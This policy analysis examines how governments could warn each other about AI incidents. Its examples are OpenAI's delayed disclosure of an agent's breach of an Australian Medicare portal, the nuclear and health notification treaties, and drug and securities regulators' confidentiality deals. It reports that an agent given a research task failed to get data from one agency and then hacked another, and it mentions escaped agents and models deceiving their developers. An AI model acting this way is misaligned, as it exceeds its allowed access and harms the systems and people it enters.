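The first 54 days of the delay, nearly two-thirds of it, passed before OpenAI discovered the breach. Until then, neither OpenAI nor any authority that relied on its reports could have warned Australia. OpenAI was partly responsible for the late discovery, because it had let an agent without the usual safeguards reach the internet and had not caught the misuse at the time. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

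OpenAI chose to wait the remaining 29 days. Information Age reports that Kwon told the inquiry the company had wanted a fuller picture before contacting those affected. He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which helps explain the choice of mailbox. He conceded that both the delay and the choice of mailbox were wrong.

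Kwon's explanation may be incomplete. OpenAI had also known about an incident involving a German website for weeks before discussing it publicly. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* cites a Reuters report that the company kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. OpenAI also seems to have missed an easy opportunity to tell Australia. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it by then.

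There is very little evidence that a law prevented OpenAI from warning Services Australia earlier. Secrecy duties on officials didn't stop the company from disclosing its own agent's behaviour, and it finally wrote to Services Australia directly. Such a law would have given Kwon a strong defence at the hearing, but the reasons he gave were the company's own.

A confidentiality law could have stopped an authority from telling Australia about the breach only if the authority knew about it, wanted to tell Australia and concluded that the law prevented it. None of those things is known to have happened. Officials may never have had a report that a confidentiality clause could cover, so the breach doesn't show that such clauses are harmless.

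Australia was responsible for some of the later delay, because the email took nine days to get from the mailbox to the officials responsible for national cyber incidents and AI safety. An intruder could have done a lot in that time, so which office receives a warning matters almost as much as when the warning arrives.

### Direct notice from the company

A company that warns a foreign government directly avoids most of the legal problems described in the previous sections. It also has the agent's logs, which an authority holding a four-item Californian report wouldn't have. The victim may have no other way of finding out, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

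On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Two days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as the company was confident that an incident had occurred. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, he didn't commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

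"Confident" gives the company a lot of discretion. At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon had said that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as quoted by Information Age. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI needs to be confident only that something happened, not about the cause or the damage. But a company could spend four weeks becoming confident. A deadline that runs from the first reasonable suspicion would prevent that, but it would cause some false alarms.

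Lehane made the fair point about those false alarms that some governments want a thorough analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to know at once. He favours common international standards, similar to the norms for reporting software flaws, with each government choosing its own deadline. The simplest arrangement would be a short notice straight away and a fuller one later. The Medicare email shows why the second notice matters, because the first statement about credentials held up for less than three weeks.

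OpenAI is also working with the Australian government on formal reporting protocols. A useful protocol would at least specify which office can be reached at any hour and who contacts the minister.

### Australia's planned rules

Australia doesn't intend to rely on voluntary notice for long. On 10 November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. The one on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), cautiously asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date.

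The government has announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Legislation is due in parliament in 2027. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, and Kwon said this would give companies clear expectations.

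Both the rapid review and the parliamentary inquiry also support protecting companies that report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the inquiry's final report, describes a "limited-use" rule. Regulators could not penalise a company using the information it must report about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and penalise it based on other evidence.

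Limited use is a promising model for sharing reports abroad because it can protect a company from punishment without keeping the report secret. Australia could in principle send the report to Singapore if Singapore also promised not to use it against the company, but the legislation would need to allow this. If Parliament restricts the purposes for which officials may use reports and leaves out warning other countries, Australian officials will face the same uncertainty as Californian ones.

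### Countries at risk but not yet affected

Direct notice works for a country that the company knows its agent has entered. Suppose a country called Belmar runs a health statistics portal much like Australia's, and the agent never tried to access it. Belmar is not an affected party, so under OpenAI's promise it learns nothing until the company publishes something. When OpenAI reports findings from its review of past runs, it lets affected organisations decide whether to be named publicly. If they decline, it publishes a general account of what it found and did.

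The agent's behaviour mattered more to Belmar than the flaw in the Medicare portal. An agent with an ordinary research task had failed to get data from one government agency and then hacked another. Any government with a data portal could have used that information in August to check its logs for similar visits and tighten its public reporting pages. The flaw itself might not have mattered much to Belmar. Services Australia set up a team to fix coding vulnerabilities in its statistics services, which suggests that the weakness was in its own software.

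Belmar couldn't count on Australia to pass the warning on, either. On 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The agency was still checking its logs, and a victim has good reasons not to disclose a weakness it is repairing. But if the company and the victim both keep quiet, no other country learns of the danger, even though no secrecy law applies to the company.

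OpenAI also cannot easily work out who else to tell. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If it sent every notice to every government, some recipients would learn about unpatched flaws in other countries' systems. It could instead send them a warning about the behaviour without the sensitive details, but someone must decide whether a single break-in reveals a general danger, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't.

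Singapore's request seems aimed at this problem. Shanmugam asked companies for details of incidents, while Lehane promised to notify the affected organisations in Singapore. If an agent entered only an Australian server, as in the Medicare breach, no organisation in Singapore would be affected, and OpenAI could keep Lehane's promise without telling Singapore anything about the incident.

Australia's proposals could go further than OpenAI's promise if the eventual law covers misaligned behaviour wherever it occurs. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee also wants independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such an expert could tell the Australian government about a dangerous agent before it reached an Australian website. For companies that train their models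 abroad, the committee suggests working through the network of national AI safety institutes. Because of the Trade Secrets Act, an American institute's staff would then need legal authority to tell the Australians what they had seen.

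## Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks: treaties that require notification

Two binding treaties, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the International Health Regulations, require governments to warn each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Neither has a general exception for information that a country's own law makes secret. They protect sensitive information by limiting what a government must send and what recipients may do with it. No treaty of this kind covers AI incidents.

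### What the nuclear convention requires

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. In September, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects peaceful uses of nuclear energy, adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) at a special session. The United States and China are both parties.

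The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country to notify others when radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty applies even if nobody is hurt. A similar rule for AI would have covered the escape in Arden on the first day. The Convention's weakness is that it lets the country with the accident judge its significance and doesn't define "significance".

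That country must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the release has affected or may affect. The Convention sets no deadline in hours. Article 4, reproduced in BNRA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, requires the IAEA to immediately inform all the parties, its own member states and relevant international organisations. A country outside the path of the radiation therefore learns of the accident, whereas OpenAI has promised to notify only affected organisations.

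The initial message covers only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The notifying country must then promptly supply whatever details it has from the list in Article 5, such as the cause and the protective measures. It must also send updates and, where reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected states. Article 2 limits these details to information relevant to minimising the radiological consequences abroad, so a government can explain that a cooling system failed without sending the reactor's blueprints.

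Article 5 also lets recipients use the details without restriction unless the sender provided them in confidence. A government can therefore ask for secrecy, but this rule doesn't excuse it from sending the information. Parties to the nuclear convention accept the rule when they join, so they don't have to negotiate a confidentiality arrangement during an accident, as officials might have to under the EU AI Act.

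This protection is weak, though, because the Convention doesn't specify who in the receiving government may read a confidential file and sets no penalty for leaking it. The rule also covers only the Article 5 details, and the IAEA passes the initial message on to everyone.

Notification is voluntary for the most secret accidents. Article 3 says that states "may" report accidents outside the main duty, which in practice means those involving nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would report such accidents, but the Convention doesn't oblige them to.

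### What the health regulations require

The International Health Regulations, a treaty administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), require countries to notify WHO of any event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern. Officials answer four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

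National authorities should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Notification can therefore take up to three days even when both deadlines are met. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) also requires each country to have a national office that WHO can reach at all times. A similar office could have helped Australia in September 2026, when OpenAI's warning sat in a public mailbox overnight.

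WHO can make inquiries before a government reports an event. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, governments must verify information that WHO picks up from informal and unofficial sources, such as a newspaper story or a doctor's post online. The government has 24 hours to acknowledge WHO's request and provide the public health information it has. WHO can keep a source's identity confidential where that is justified. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. Governments that find imported cases or contaminated goods should also report the danger, even if it began elsewhere.

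Article 11 limits what WHO passes on. In general, WHO must send countries, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. But it normally can't make a government's own notification generally available to other countries until one of these conditions applies:

- WHO has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the country can't carry them out.
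- The movement of people or goods requires immediate international measures.

The reporting government can agree to earlier release. WHO must consult it before sharing the information but doesn't need its consent once a condition applies. These limits don't cover reports that WHO gathers from other sources, so a government has some reason to report an outbreak before a journalist does.

An AI treaty could borrow Article 11 for full incident reports, since companies and governments would probably be more candid with a recipient that did not share them. The article is a poor model for short warnings, and the nuclear convention's immediate circulation to everyone works better for those. If an international body had to wait until the agent's spread to Belmar was confirmed before issuing a warning, the hospitals would lose days when they could have disconnected their backups.

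Article 45 covers personal data. A government that receives information about an identifiable patient must keep it confidential and process it anonymously, as its national law requires. It may disclose the data if this is essential for managing a health risk, but may not use more than it needs or keep it longer than necessary. Personal data is an easier problem than trade secrets for AI warnings, which could nearly always leave out the names of victims and engineers.

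### Which countries have accepted the 2024 amendments

Countries amended the Regulations in 2024, after the Covid-19 pandemic (WHO, 2024). The Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 2024) lists Articles 6, 8, 10, 11 and 45 among those changed. The amendments add a category of "pandemic emergency" and require each country to designate a national authority for the Regulations. They give WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

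Amendments take effect for every party that doesn't reject them in time. These took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Shideed and Barragán Montes, in *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation by two WHO officials, give this breakdown of the 197 parties:

| Version in force | Parties |
|---|---|
| Regulations with the 2014, 2022 and 2024 amendments | 184 |
| Regulations with the 2014 and 2022 amendments | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
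| Regulations with the 2014 amendments | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

The breakdown may already be out of date. A country can withdraw its rejection at any time, and the four countries in the last row had longer to decide. For each of them, the 2024 amendments would take effect in September 2026 unless it rejected them. The 24-hour duty doesn't depend on whether a country accepts the amendments, because it was already in the 2005 text.

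The United States is the hardest case because it completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Countries outside WHO can be parties to the Regulations, and the presentation still counts the United States as one. But a lawyer could dispute whether a country that became a party as a WHO member remains one after leaving WHO.

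### Two governments that kept quiet

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked governments whether they had released any, and none said they had. In 2019, Olivier Masson and dozens of colleagues published an analysis of more than 1,300 measurements that pointed to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia as the source. Russia's weather service had by then confirmed high readings near the site, but the state nuclear company denied that an accident had occurred there.

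If the analysis is right, Russia failed to notify other states of a release that crossed its borders. It might not have breached the Convention, because the concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, and Russia could argue that they had no "radiological safety significance" for another state. Secrecy may have influenced what Mayak's managers told Moscow, since the complex has a military history and stands beside a closed town. But Russia said there was no accident to report, not that its secrecy laws stopped it from reporting one. That looks more like a political choice, unless the managers misled the government.

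At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, on 31 December 2019, WHO picked up a public statement by Wuhan's health commission about a pneumonia cluster. According to WHO's timeline, it asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, though the Regulations allow 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the genome was not public until a team of scientists released it on 11 January.

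Confidentiality rules did play a part. On 3 January, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish information about the outbreak without permission. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that a local government could disclose such information only with authorisation. These rules explain why a scientist or a mayor kept quiet, but not why the national government delayed, since it could have given permission at any time.

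Secrecy law was more directly responsible for the delays in reporting SARS in 2003. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, Chinese rules from 1996 made infectious disease outbreaks a state secret until the health ministry announced them. An expert report on the new disease reached Guangdong's health bureau marked "top secret" and went unopened for three days because nobody with authority to open it was available. The international health regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to notify WHO of a new disease. The delays over SARS helped persuade governments to replace those regulations in 2005.

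### How a treaty changes an official's position

A notification treaty binds the state, but the official who has to send the notification must also follow the state's secrecy law. Suppose Arden signs a treaty that requires it to warn other countries about escaped AI agents, and its secrecy law still punishes disclosure to foreign governments. An official who obeys the secrecy law puts Arden in breach of the treaty, and one who sends the warning may be prosecuted.

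Arden has no excuse under international law. Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) quotes Article 27, under which a country "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify breaking a treaty. Article 46, in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), makes a narrow exception for a country that joined the treaty in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. An ordinary secrecy statute wouldn't qualify. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it is still bound by the rule in Article 27 because that rule is also part of customary international law.

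Article 27 doesn't protect the official, however, because Arden's courts may apply the secrecy law even while Arden is breaking its promise to Belmar. Domestic law therefore has to give officials the power to send the warning. In some countries a ratified treaty can do this, while in others the legislature must act. In Ireland, for example, a treaty becomes domestic law only if parliament decides so, and an Act of 1991, published in the Irish Statute Book, reproduced the nuclear convention.

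Approving a treaty is also a separate step from giving officials the power to carry it out. Germany needed legislation before it could accept the 2024 health amendments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. A parliament could pass such a law without amending the secrecy statute. The United States joined earlier versions of the Regulations by executive agreement, as KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* notes. An AI treaty joined by executive agreement might not satisfy the Trade Secrets Act's "authorized by law" exception.

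A notification treaty would place the EU under the kind of obligation that Article 78(4) of the AI Act preserves, so the arguments about whether that paragraph reaches beyond the Union would matter much less.

A political commitment has none of these effects. If Arden's president only announces that the country will share warnings, Article 27 doesn't apply because there is no treaty to break, and the secrecy law doesn't change. The US–China incident channel appears to be a political commitment.

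Treaties also have weak remedies. No country brought a formal international claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. A government that expects no lawsuit may still comply because it wants warnings from other countries, but this incentive depends on those countries noticing when it fails to notify them.

### Does trade law forbid the warning?

Governments also have a treaty duty to protect trade secrets. Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, requires members to let companies stop others from disclosing, acquiring or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A company could argue that sending its incident report to Belmar breaks this rule.

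The argument is weak, at least when one government gives a report to another under a promise of confidentiality. The rule is aimed at unfair competition, such as a rival bribing an employee, and a safety official who warns a hospital abroad isn't competing with anyone. The company would have a stronger complaint if Belmar passed the report to a Belmar AI developer.

Another paragraph of Article 39 protects data that companies submit to governments, but only undisclosed test data that a government requires before approving medicines or agricultural chemicals with new ingredients, so AI incident reports fall outside it. Governments may disclose even this data "where necessary to protect the public", and the text leaves open which country's public this means. TRIPS also has a security exception, in Article 73, but it is limited to situations such as war or another emergency in international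 relations and would rarely cover a runaway agent.

### An AI version of the nuclear list

The table adapts the eight items in Article 5 of the nuclear convention to an escaped AI agent. The last column concerns the AI developer's trade secrets.

| Nuclear convention | Possible AI notification | Would it touch trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, exact location where appropriate, and nature of the accident | When the agent escaped, which networks it entered and what it did there | No |
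| Facility or activity involved | The developer, the model and the task it was performing | Sometimes, for example if the model is unreleased |
| Cause and foreseeable development | Which control failed and what the agent may do next | Yes, if the explanation reveals training methods or safeguards |
| General characteristics of the release, such as its composition and quantity | The agent's relevant abilities, the number of copies and the passwords it holds | Partly: abilities may be secret, but the number of copies rarely is |
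| Weather and water conditions that affect the spread | Software and connections through which the agent could spread | Rarely, but it may expose another company's unpatched flaw |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Signs of intrusion, such as internet addresses and altered files | No, if the sender leaves out full transcripts |
| Protective measures taken or planned off-site | Steps such as disconnecting software or changing passwords | No |
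| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Whether the agent is still running and when it should stop | Sometimes, if the forecast includes internal test results |

Only the cause is likely to require much editing. The other items either contain no trade secrets or would still serve as a warning with the secrets removed. For example, a sender can write "the agent can guess weak passwords" without attaching the evaluation that showed it.

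The nuclear list is a less reliable guide to what countries should share after a security incident, because the name of a vulnerable program might help someone carry out a second attack, while wind forecasts don't help anyone cause a second accident. Telling everyone about an unpatched flaw, as the IAEA does with nuclear accidents, would be dangerous. Under an AI treaty, all countries could receive a general warning and only those that use the software could be told its name, although that may be most countries if it is popular backup software.

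Trade secrets were a smaller problem for both treaties than they are for AI incident reporting. Disease notifications mostly contain information from hospitals and laboratories, and nuclear notifications describe a release whose effects have little commercial value. An AI company, however, may regard information about its model's dangerous behaviour as valuable research.

### Events that nobody outside can see

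Governments have a reason to be honest about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks because foreigners can often detect the radiation or illness. Swedish instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident, and a sick traveller can reveal an outbreak that a government wants to hide. AI incidents leave much less evidence outside the laboratory. An AI agent that enters a foreign hospital's servers leaves traces there, but the hospital has to notice them and work out where they came from. Services Australia, for example, had not done this before OpenAI's email.

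WHO's verification procedure could still help with escapes like these. If Belmar's hospitals found strange connections from Arden, they could tell an international body, which would ask Arden for an explanation within 24 hours. Arden would then have to check with its developers instead of waiting for one of them to volunteer the information.

The procedure wouldn't work for a model that deceives its developer inside the company's network. Foreign hospitals have no logs to check, and a rival government may learn nothing until a released product behaves the same way. The evidence is with the company's staff and in its monitoring systems, so an international body would have to rely on whistleblowers or on inspectors inside the laboratory.

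Another remedy is to make domestic reporting part of the treaty, as the health regulations do. They oblige countries to build the capacity to detect outbreaks and pass reports from local clinics up to the national office. An AI treaty could similarly oblige countries to make developers report escapes and serious deception before anyone is harmed. Without that requirement, Arden could comply fully with the treaty and still have no reports to share with Belmar.

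## Medicines and securities regulators: exchanging company secrets by agreement

Regulators of medicines and of securities (investments such as shares and bonds) send confidential company information, sometimes including trade secrets, abroad under written arrangements in which the recipient promises to protect it. The US medicines regulator and some securities regulators needed new laws before they could take part fully. Regulators mostly use these arrangements for factory inspections and fraud investigations, where a delay of a few weeks usually does less harm than it would after an AI agent has escaped.

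### The American ban and the rule for foreign officials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns how companies make drugs when it approves new drugs and inspects factories. Section 331(j) of title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to reveal a trade secret about a "method or process" acquired through this work, and breaking the ban is a crime. The ban has exceptions for the health department's staff and for court cases under the medicines law, but not for foreign governments.

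Section 331(j) covers less than the Trade Secrets Act but is stricter, because it has no exception for disclosures that another law authorises. The FDA therefore needed Congress to lift the ban on disclosure.

For other confidential information, such as unpublished safety data, the FDA could write its own rule. The trade publication Pink Sheet reports in *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization* that the version issued in November 1993 let officials share non-public facts about a product's safety, effectiveness or quality with foreign governments.

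Section 20.89 of the FDA's regulations, *Communications with foreign government officials* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015), starts by treating a foreign official like any member of the public. Under a companion rule, a record that the FDA gives to one member of the public must be available to everyone, so emailing a record to a foreign ministry could have made it available to competitors. California's Public Records Act creates much the same risk for AI incident reports.

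Section 20.89 makes an exception for foreign officials who do similar work to the FDA's. Their agency must show in writing that it has the legal authority to protect the information. It must also promise in writing not to disclose the information unless the company gives written permission or the FDA confirms that the information is no longer confidential. The FDA must find that the company has authorised the transfer or that the transfer would serve public health. If these conditions are met, sending the record abroad doesn't entitle the public to see it.

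In *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (2000), the FDA extended the rule to international organisations. It has since made a confidentiality arrangement with the World Health Organization. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, by contrast, permits sharing confidential information only with foreign regulators.

The FDA's rule still barred officials from sharing manufacturing secrets with other countries unless the company agreed in writing or a visiting foreign scientist needed them for joint work on the FDA's premises.

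### What Congress allowed in 2012

Congress made an exception to the ban in July 2012. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* now lets the FDA give foreign governments information that section 331(j) protects. The head of the FDA must first certify that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and cannot delegate that decision. The foreign government must also promise in writing to protect the information until the company permits disclosure or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

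The FDA may share only certain information, even with a certified government. It may share secrets from a factory inspection if the recipient could have obtained them itself and will use them only for civil regulation, not criminal prosecution. It may share other secrets as part of an investigation, or "to alert the foreign government to the potential need for an investigation", but only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

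The power to alert is the closest thing in American medicines law to a power to warn Belmar about an escaped AI agent. The FDA can use it before anyone is hurt, and the statute doesn't require the foreign government to ask first or the people at risk to be American. But the certification and the written agreement have to be in place even for an urgent alert. If Belmar had neither, the FDA could still publish a warning that a drug was contaminated, but it couldn't describe the secret manufacturing step that caused the contamination.

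Congress also let the FDA refuse public requests for certain drug information that a foreign agency volunteered on condition of secrecy, provided that a written agreement covers it. The protection lasts for the period set in the agreement, or at most 36 months if the agreement sets none. It doesn't allow officials to withhold anything from Congress or defy a court order. New York's RAISE Act has no such provision for foreign AI reports.

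### The working parts of the 2017 commitment

The EU and the United States had exchanged confidential information about medicines since 2003, but the FDA blacked out the trade secrets in its inspection reports before sending them, according to Pink Sheet. In August 2017, the FDA certified the European Commission's health department and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU. Each side signed a confidentiality commitment, and the FDA could then send the two EU bodies complete reports.

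The European commitment and the American one have the same basic parts:

1. Each side assesses the other's law. The FDA certified that the two European bodies could protect trade secrets, and both sides must promptly report any change in law or policy that affects their ability to keep their promises.
2. Each side gives a written undertaking. The European one is cautious, because it promises secrecy only as far as the exceptions in the EU's public-access law allow, as the EU's courts interpret them.
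3. The recipient accepts limits on use. The European bodies may use trade secrets from American factory inspections only for civil and administrative regulation.
4. The recipient needs consent before it publishes. The FDA promises not to publish European information unless its owner agrees in writing or the European side states that it is no longer confidential.
5. Each side gives notice of demands for access. If a court or a legislature tries to obtain the information, the recipient warns the sender and tries to keep it from becoming public. The European bodies do so only if the warning wouldn't harm the court's or parliament's inquiry.

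When the sender shares confidential information, it also has to tell the recipient that the information is confidential. Otherwise, an official in Belmar would have to guess which parts of a file from Arden could go to the hospitals.

The commitment is clearer than the AI Act about onward sharing. The European bodies may pass the FDA's trade secrets to a national regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA.

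Neither side can sue over a breach, because the texts expressly create no legal obligations. The penalty is that the other side may stop sharing. The FDA's *International Arrangements* explains that a confidentiality commitment must be in place before non-public information can be shared, but that the commitment never requires anyone to share it.

### Seven years from the law to routine exchange

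After the 2012 law passed, it took five years to reach a commitment with the EU and seven to include every member state. Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, reported that the FDA still had to sign a confidentiality agreement with each country before that country's regulator could see unredacted reports.

The FDA was also preparing to rely on European inspections instead of repeating them, an arrangement called mutual recognition. Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, explains that from 2014 FDA experts observed audits of all 28 national inspectorates to check that their standards resembled American ones. They also checked each country's conflict-of-interest rules. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the agreement took effect in November 2017, and the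 FDA approved the last country, Slovakia, in July 2019. An earlier agreement from 1998 had never fully worked. The FDA finished its assessments for veterinary medicines only in May 2026.

Much of this work tested whether European inspectors were competent, which matters less when one state is warning another. Arden can tell Belmar's officials to disconnect their backups without knowing whether those officials could inspect an AI laboratory.

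Once the reports could move, the FDA used them a good deal. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, counts the inspections that the FDA replaced with reports of European regulators' inspections in their own countries:

| US fiscal year | FDA inspections replaced |
|---|---|
| 2019 | About 100 |
| 2020 | Over 160 |
| 2023 | Almost 200 |

These figures measure saved inspections. They don't show how many dangers one regulator learned of from another, or how quickly.

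GAO also found that reports from regulators without a mutual recognition agreement took more work to use. One foreign inspection report was only three pages long and had too little detail for the FDA. California's short incident reports could have the same problem.

### Securities regulators and bank secrecy

Suppose a trader in Belmar buys shares through a bank in Arden just before a takeover. Belmar's securities regulator can see the suspicious purchase but needs the bank's records to identify the buyer. Arden's bank secrecy law may forbid anyone to hand over those records.

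After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' global association, wrote an agreement to deal with cases like this. Under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), regulators collect and share bank records, trading records and the identities of account owners. A signatory can't refuse to help merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country.

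Regulators must show that they can cooperate before they sign. According to IOSCO's *MoU FAQS*, they state that no domestic secrecy law should prevent them from providing these records, and they submit copies of their laws with a questionnaire that includes a separate question on "Secrecy or Blocking Laws". A team of experienced regulators checks the answers, and a committee decides whether to admit the applicant. The team checks only whether the law gives the regulator the necessary powers, so a regulator with adequate laws could be admitted even if it did not intend to cooperate. IOSCO can later remove a signatory that proves unwilling or unable to cooperate.

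Applicants without the necessary powers could commit to seeking them, and IOSCO listed those applicants separately. DerivSource, a trade publication, once counted 43 jurisdictions that had gone through the checks and were expected to remove the remaining obstacles.

South Korea was on that list. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight* reports that it and Uruguay later qualified as full signatories. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* reports that the decision was made at IOSCO's annual conference in Montreal, which was in 2010. The memorandum requires applicants to obtain the missing legal authority before they sign, so South Korea's admission implies that its legal powers had changed.

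In September 2013, IOSCO also approved measures to restrict the influence of members that hadn't signed, which it regarded as potential safe havens for wrongdoers, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* reports that those members could no longer nominate candidates for leadership positions and lost their votes and their places on policy committees.

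The memorandum had 131 signatories in February 2026, according to IOSCO (2026). Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) names Belize's regulator as the latest to join, in May, which probably brings the total to 132. Regulators exchanged information under it 56 times in 2003 and 5,532 times in 2021, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. Part of that growth reflects the larger membership, but regulators evidently found the system worth using.

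The confidentiality terms resemble those for medicines. The recipient may use the records for the investigation it described and related enforcement, including public court proceedings, and needs the sender's consent for any other use. If someone makes a legally enforceable demand for the records, the recipient must tell the sender before complying and raise any exemptions that apply.

The memorandum isn't legally binding and doesn't override domestic law. A regulator may refuse a request if complying would break that law, or on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest". It must explain a refusal, but a government that considers an AI incident embarrassing could easily cite those interests to avoid sharing information about it.

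### Why AI warnings are harder

Medicines and securities regulators exchange company secrets with foreign regulators that have similar powers. The FDA may share secrets from an inspection only with a government that could have obtained them itself, so the company loses relatively little from the exchange. In AI, that condition would exclude many of the countries that need warning. Belmar, for example, may have no frontier developer and no law that lets its officials demand an incident report.

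The offices that receive AI incident reports also differ, ranging from a financial regulator to an emergency agency. An arrangement for AI incidents would need to name the offices on each side, because "the regulator" could mean several bodies or none.

A bigger difficulty is that a regulator can't request information about an event it doesn't know about. Belmar's securities regulator can ask about a trade because it saw the trade on its own exchange, but Services Australia couldn't have asked an American agency about the Medicare breach because it didn't know about it.

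Both older systems also allow regulators to share unrequested information. IOSCO's memorandum tells signatories to make "all reasonable efforts" to volunteer information likely to help another regulator enforce its laws, and the 2012 law lets the FDA send alerts. But the detailed rules are better suited to requests. The memorandum's limits on use cover only information supplied on request, although its general duty of confidentiality also covers volunteered help. A regulator that volunteers sensitive information would therefore be wise to state its own conditions.

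Under the EU–US commitment, the FDA may provide trade secrets "at FDA's discretion and upon request". This wording could exclude an unrequested alert, even though the statute doesn't require a request. The two European bodies could avoid the problem by making a standing request for every alert about a dangerous drug. An AI arrangement could let either side share information without a request.

A state that receives an AI warning may be a rival of the state that sends it. Rivals can still sign agreements to share information, as the American and Chinese securities regulators did when they joined IOSCO's memorandum, China's in 2007, but rivalry can make an agreement much less useful. In 2012 the American regulator charged the Chinese affiliates of large accounting firms with refusing to hand over audit papers for fraud investigations. The firms replied that Chinese law, including the law on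 state secrets, prevented them. China could argue that its promise in the memorandum covered bank, trading and ownership records, not audit papers. The two countries did not agree on how American officials could inspect Chinese auditors until 2022.

A rival could also do more damage with an AI incident report than with a bank statement. If a securities regulator misuses a trader's records in court, the sender will probably hear about it, but Arden may never find out if Belmar's intelligence service uses an unpatched flaw from Arden's report. Belmar's promise to use the report only for defence would therefore be hard to check.

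### An arrangement for warnings only

Governments can sign an arrangement before any incident happens and limit it to warnings. That removes much of the work that slowed down the medicines regulators. If Arden sends no trade secrets, it doesn't have to certify that Belmar can protect them.

The five parts of the medicines commitment would then look rather different:

| Part | Medicines commitment, for trade secrets | Possible AI arrangement, for warnings only |
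|---|---|---|
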